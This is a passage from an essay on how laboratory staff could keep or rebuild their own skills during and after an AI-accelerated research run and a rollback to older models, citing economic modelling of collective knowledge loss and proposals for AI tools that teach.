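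Time without the newer models might also help staff recover their own abilities. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar have modelled what happens when accurate AI advice gives people less reason to learn, in work summarised in MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026). In their model, people who study a problem for themselves also add to shared knowledge, which shrinks when they stop. That makes further learning less rewarding, and below a certain point learning and shared knowledge can decline together. The economists propose starting with a temporary moratorium on AI agents so that people can rebuild shared knowledge.

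Their model is purely theoretical and concerns whole societies, whereas a laboratory could pay its researchers to study regardless of the immediate reward. The idea of a threshold is still relevant, because staff who had followed most of an accelerated run could use the time after a rollback to work through the rest, while staff who had lost track early might not know where to begin. The length of the run could therefore matter as much as how far the laboratory rolled back.

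While the run was still going on, the laboratory could influence how much its staff retained. *Agents That Teach* (2026) argues that programmers used to learn a great deal by accident as they solved problems, and that they won't when they work with AI agents unless the tools are designed to teach them. After each major result, for example, a laboratory could have one engineer rebuild a small version without AI help. The exercise would show what people understood and help them supervise the systems and notice problems. It would also make them better able to repeat the run later, so a laboratory that expected to need a lasting rollback would have to decide beforehand whether it wanted its staff to have that ability.
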